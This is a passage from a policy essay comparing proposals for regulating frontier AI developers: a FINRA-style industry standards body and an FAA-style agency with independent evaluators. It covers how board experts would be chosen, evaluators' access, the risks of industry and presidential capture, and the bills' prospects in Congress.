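Whoever appoints the six experts can decide many of these votes in advance. If the companies or the president chose them, one sympathetic expert would provide the dissenting vote and six would provide the whole majority, even though the board would still look independent on paper.

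Thomas would have a nominating committee with an independent majority propose candidates. Each candidate would then need the support of most industry members and most sitting independent members, and the government supervisor could veto the choice. If three of the hypothetical board's five other members came from industry, two of them could reject anyone proposed for an expert seat. This process would probably produce independent members whom the industry respects, as Thomas wants, but also exclude anyone who had campaigned for strict licensing.

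The first experts cannot be chosen this way, because there would be no sitting members to approve them. Thomas suggests that the statute could name them or set up a selection committee with members from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics. That first choice could have lasting effects, because he wants terms of more than four years, would let only the board remove its members, and would give the first experts a say over their successors.

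He also doubts that the board needs Turing Award winners. He would prefer people with political judgement and experience of challenging management, more like activist investors than eminent academics. This makes sense if the staff are good. But a board that can't follow the tests has to trust whoever runs them, so safety experts on the staff could have more power than safety experts on the board would.

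### Amodei's agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He preferred disclosure rules in 2023 and 2024, when he thought a detailed law might miss the real dangers. By 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, and he took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as his model.

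A qualified third party would test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could "block or deter" deployment of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. It could not use this power for any other purpose, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. The testers could work for the agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei could accept private auditors too, but he would not let a private body decide which models go on sale.

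The company's legislative proposal, which came out with the essay, is more tentative. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Amodei as wanting an agency with the power to block releases from its first day. Anthropic (2026) instead lists options for legislators and suggests that they could begin with a lighter version. Under one option, the agency would have to sue for any remedy, although it might get a temporary order if a catastrophe were imminent.

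In another option, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. It could act only if one of these things had happened:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own risk assessment, or the evaluator's, had found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards.

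This limits officials' power but gives evaluators more. If an evaluator wrongly concluded that a model was safe, officials who disagreed could act only if they found fault with the evaluator or the paperwork. An evaluator who found a serious danger could not ban the model, but the finding would give the agency legal grounds to act. The European Commission's power to request safeguards has a similar limit.

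Anthropic's version is also less like aviation than Amodei's comparison suggests. The FAA must certify an aircraft design before an airline can use it. Anthropic's fourth ground for action concerns models "as deployed", and the remedies are fines, limits on models already in use, and a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem. A developer that heard nothing from the agency could release its model, which Hassabis's second stage would not allow. So the private body would have the stricter rule, although it sounds like the milder regulator.

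| Question | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's agency, with Anthropic's details |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The body, at first in consultation with the companies | The law names four risks; developers write their own safety frameworks |
| Who tests the model? | The body, with federal agencies and laboratories on national security | The developer and an independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later |
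| Who decides? | The developer at first, then the body | The agency, or a court at the agency's request |
| Who can overrule the decision or hear an appeal? | Open | A court, under an optional fast procedure |
| Who selects and pays the experts? | Selection is open; industry would pay most of the cost | The developer engages the evaluator; pooled or government funding is possible |

Anthropic's plan addresses the problem of lenient evaluators well. An agency could rate evaluators on the quality of their public reasoning and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases. Random assignment helped make pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. Evaluators could also publish their criticisms without the developer's consent, as long as they did not reveal confidential information.

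### Pressure from companies and from presidents

Critics of Hassabis's plan mostly pointed to FINRA's record. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokers who fund it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, while a consultancy, SLCG, found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises firms in securities lawsuits and relied on public information, so some of the 13 may not have deserved the label, but it is hard to believe that none did.

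Thomas replies that competing companies want their rivals watched, and that the supervisor could step in if the body did too little. Rivalry helps when a rule hurts one company more than another, but much less when every member would benefit from easier tests or from a process too expensive for newcomers. As Axios points out, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for a complex certification. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, so most start-ups would face the cost only when they had nearly caught up.

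A government agency can also depend on the companies it regulates. The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, including for Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019.

The better argument for a private body is that a president would find its board harder to purge. Thomas notes that after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The president could therefore fire the head of Amodei's agency for blocking a favoured company's model, or for refusing to block a rival's. A private body's government supervisor could still veto its rules. Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to the subjects that the statute assigns to the body.

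Neither plan would take away the export powers that the Commerce Secretary used against Anthropic, so a developer that passed every test could still lose its product the next day. TechCentral quotes the R Street Institute, a think tank, calling the export-control order "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any inconvenient company.

### How others received the two plans

Other company heads welcomed Hassabis's plan within days. Kahn lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, Jack Dorsey of Block and Aaron Levie of Box among the supporters. Sam Altman called the plan "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it a good starting point for discussions. David Sacks, who had generally opposed anything like licensing, preferred the plan to direct government regulation.

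Much of this praise involves no commitment. Altman was promoting his own plan for an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. OpenAI had also published a plan for the United States in June. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment, and policymakers would have to build much of what the plan needed to work.

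On the safety side, Bengio, scientific director of the non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily, but he wanted a clear and precise path to compulsory rules and independent audits of whether companies met them. Hassabis's only condition for moving to the second, compulsory stage is that the tests prove effective. He sets no date and doesn't say who would decide whether the tests are effective. If the companies had to agree that the tests worked, they could postpone the compulsory stage indefinitely.

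According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, has observed that similar international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, succeeded because those who ignored their standards faced real penalties. If companies can choose whether to comply, he said, the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

Open-model developers have more reason to object to the whole approach. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese company Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access, and he released his latest model openly. Hassabis would apply his tests to open and foreign models, and would give open-source developers a place on the board. Thomas would offer them less. He would give foreign developers no votes and exclude companies that deploy open models from membership. American companies could host an open model only if it appeared on a government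 register of tested models, and the public would pay for the tests. The hosting rule would reach most businesses, but it wouldn't stop a determined person from running an unregistered model at home.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Both plans depend on testers having enough access to a model to judge it. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that, although no law required it, staff from four safety and research organisations would work as "embedded assessors". Two months earlier, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

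The four organisations had much narrower access than an employee, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, disclosed that its assessors would have to involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacted them and whom the company had not approved in advance.

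OpenAI answered that this kind of work had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors. Those relationships may well deepen, but until they do, an employee who wants to warn an assessor about a problem usually has to let the company know about the conversation. Anthropic's proposed law would give evaluators unredacted risk reports, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to their questions, but no general right to interview employees.

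Martin and Kelly (2026) also rely on outside checks in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, which the legal journal Just Security published two days after OpenAI's announcement. They argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report on and independently audit. Examiners would then have less to decide, because they would check whether a developer had obeyed the constraints rather than judge how much danger is acceptable.

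### Neither plan is law

Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the new body would be operating before the end of 2026. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported three days after his essay appeared that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would have supervised the body. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the Senate Commerce Committee to consider frontier AI legislation within weeks.

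On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas that people had "floated". They prefer a new expert agency with a wider remit than Amodei's, covering competition and data protection as well as safety testing. None of these plans appears to have become a bill. The pending FRONTIER Act comes closest to Amodei's plan, since it combines outside evaluators with a government power to suspend a model.

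A strong bill would also need either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. By his count, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if they all voted for the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to join them.

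Hassabis's standards body has a better chance of avoiding a veto because it would start as a voluntary scheme and cost taxpayers little. Thomas thinks the president could help companies set up an early version without Congress, by using the Defense Production Act to protect them from competition law. But he says Congress would have to pass a statute to make membership compulsory and the rules binding.
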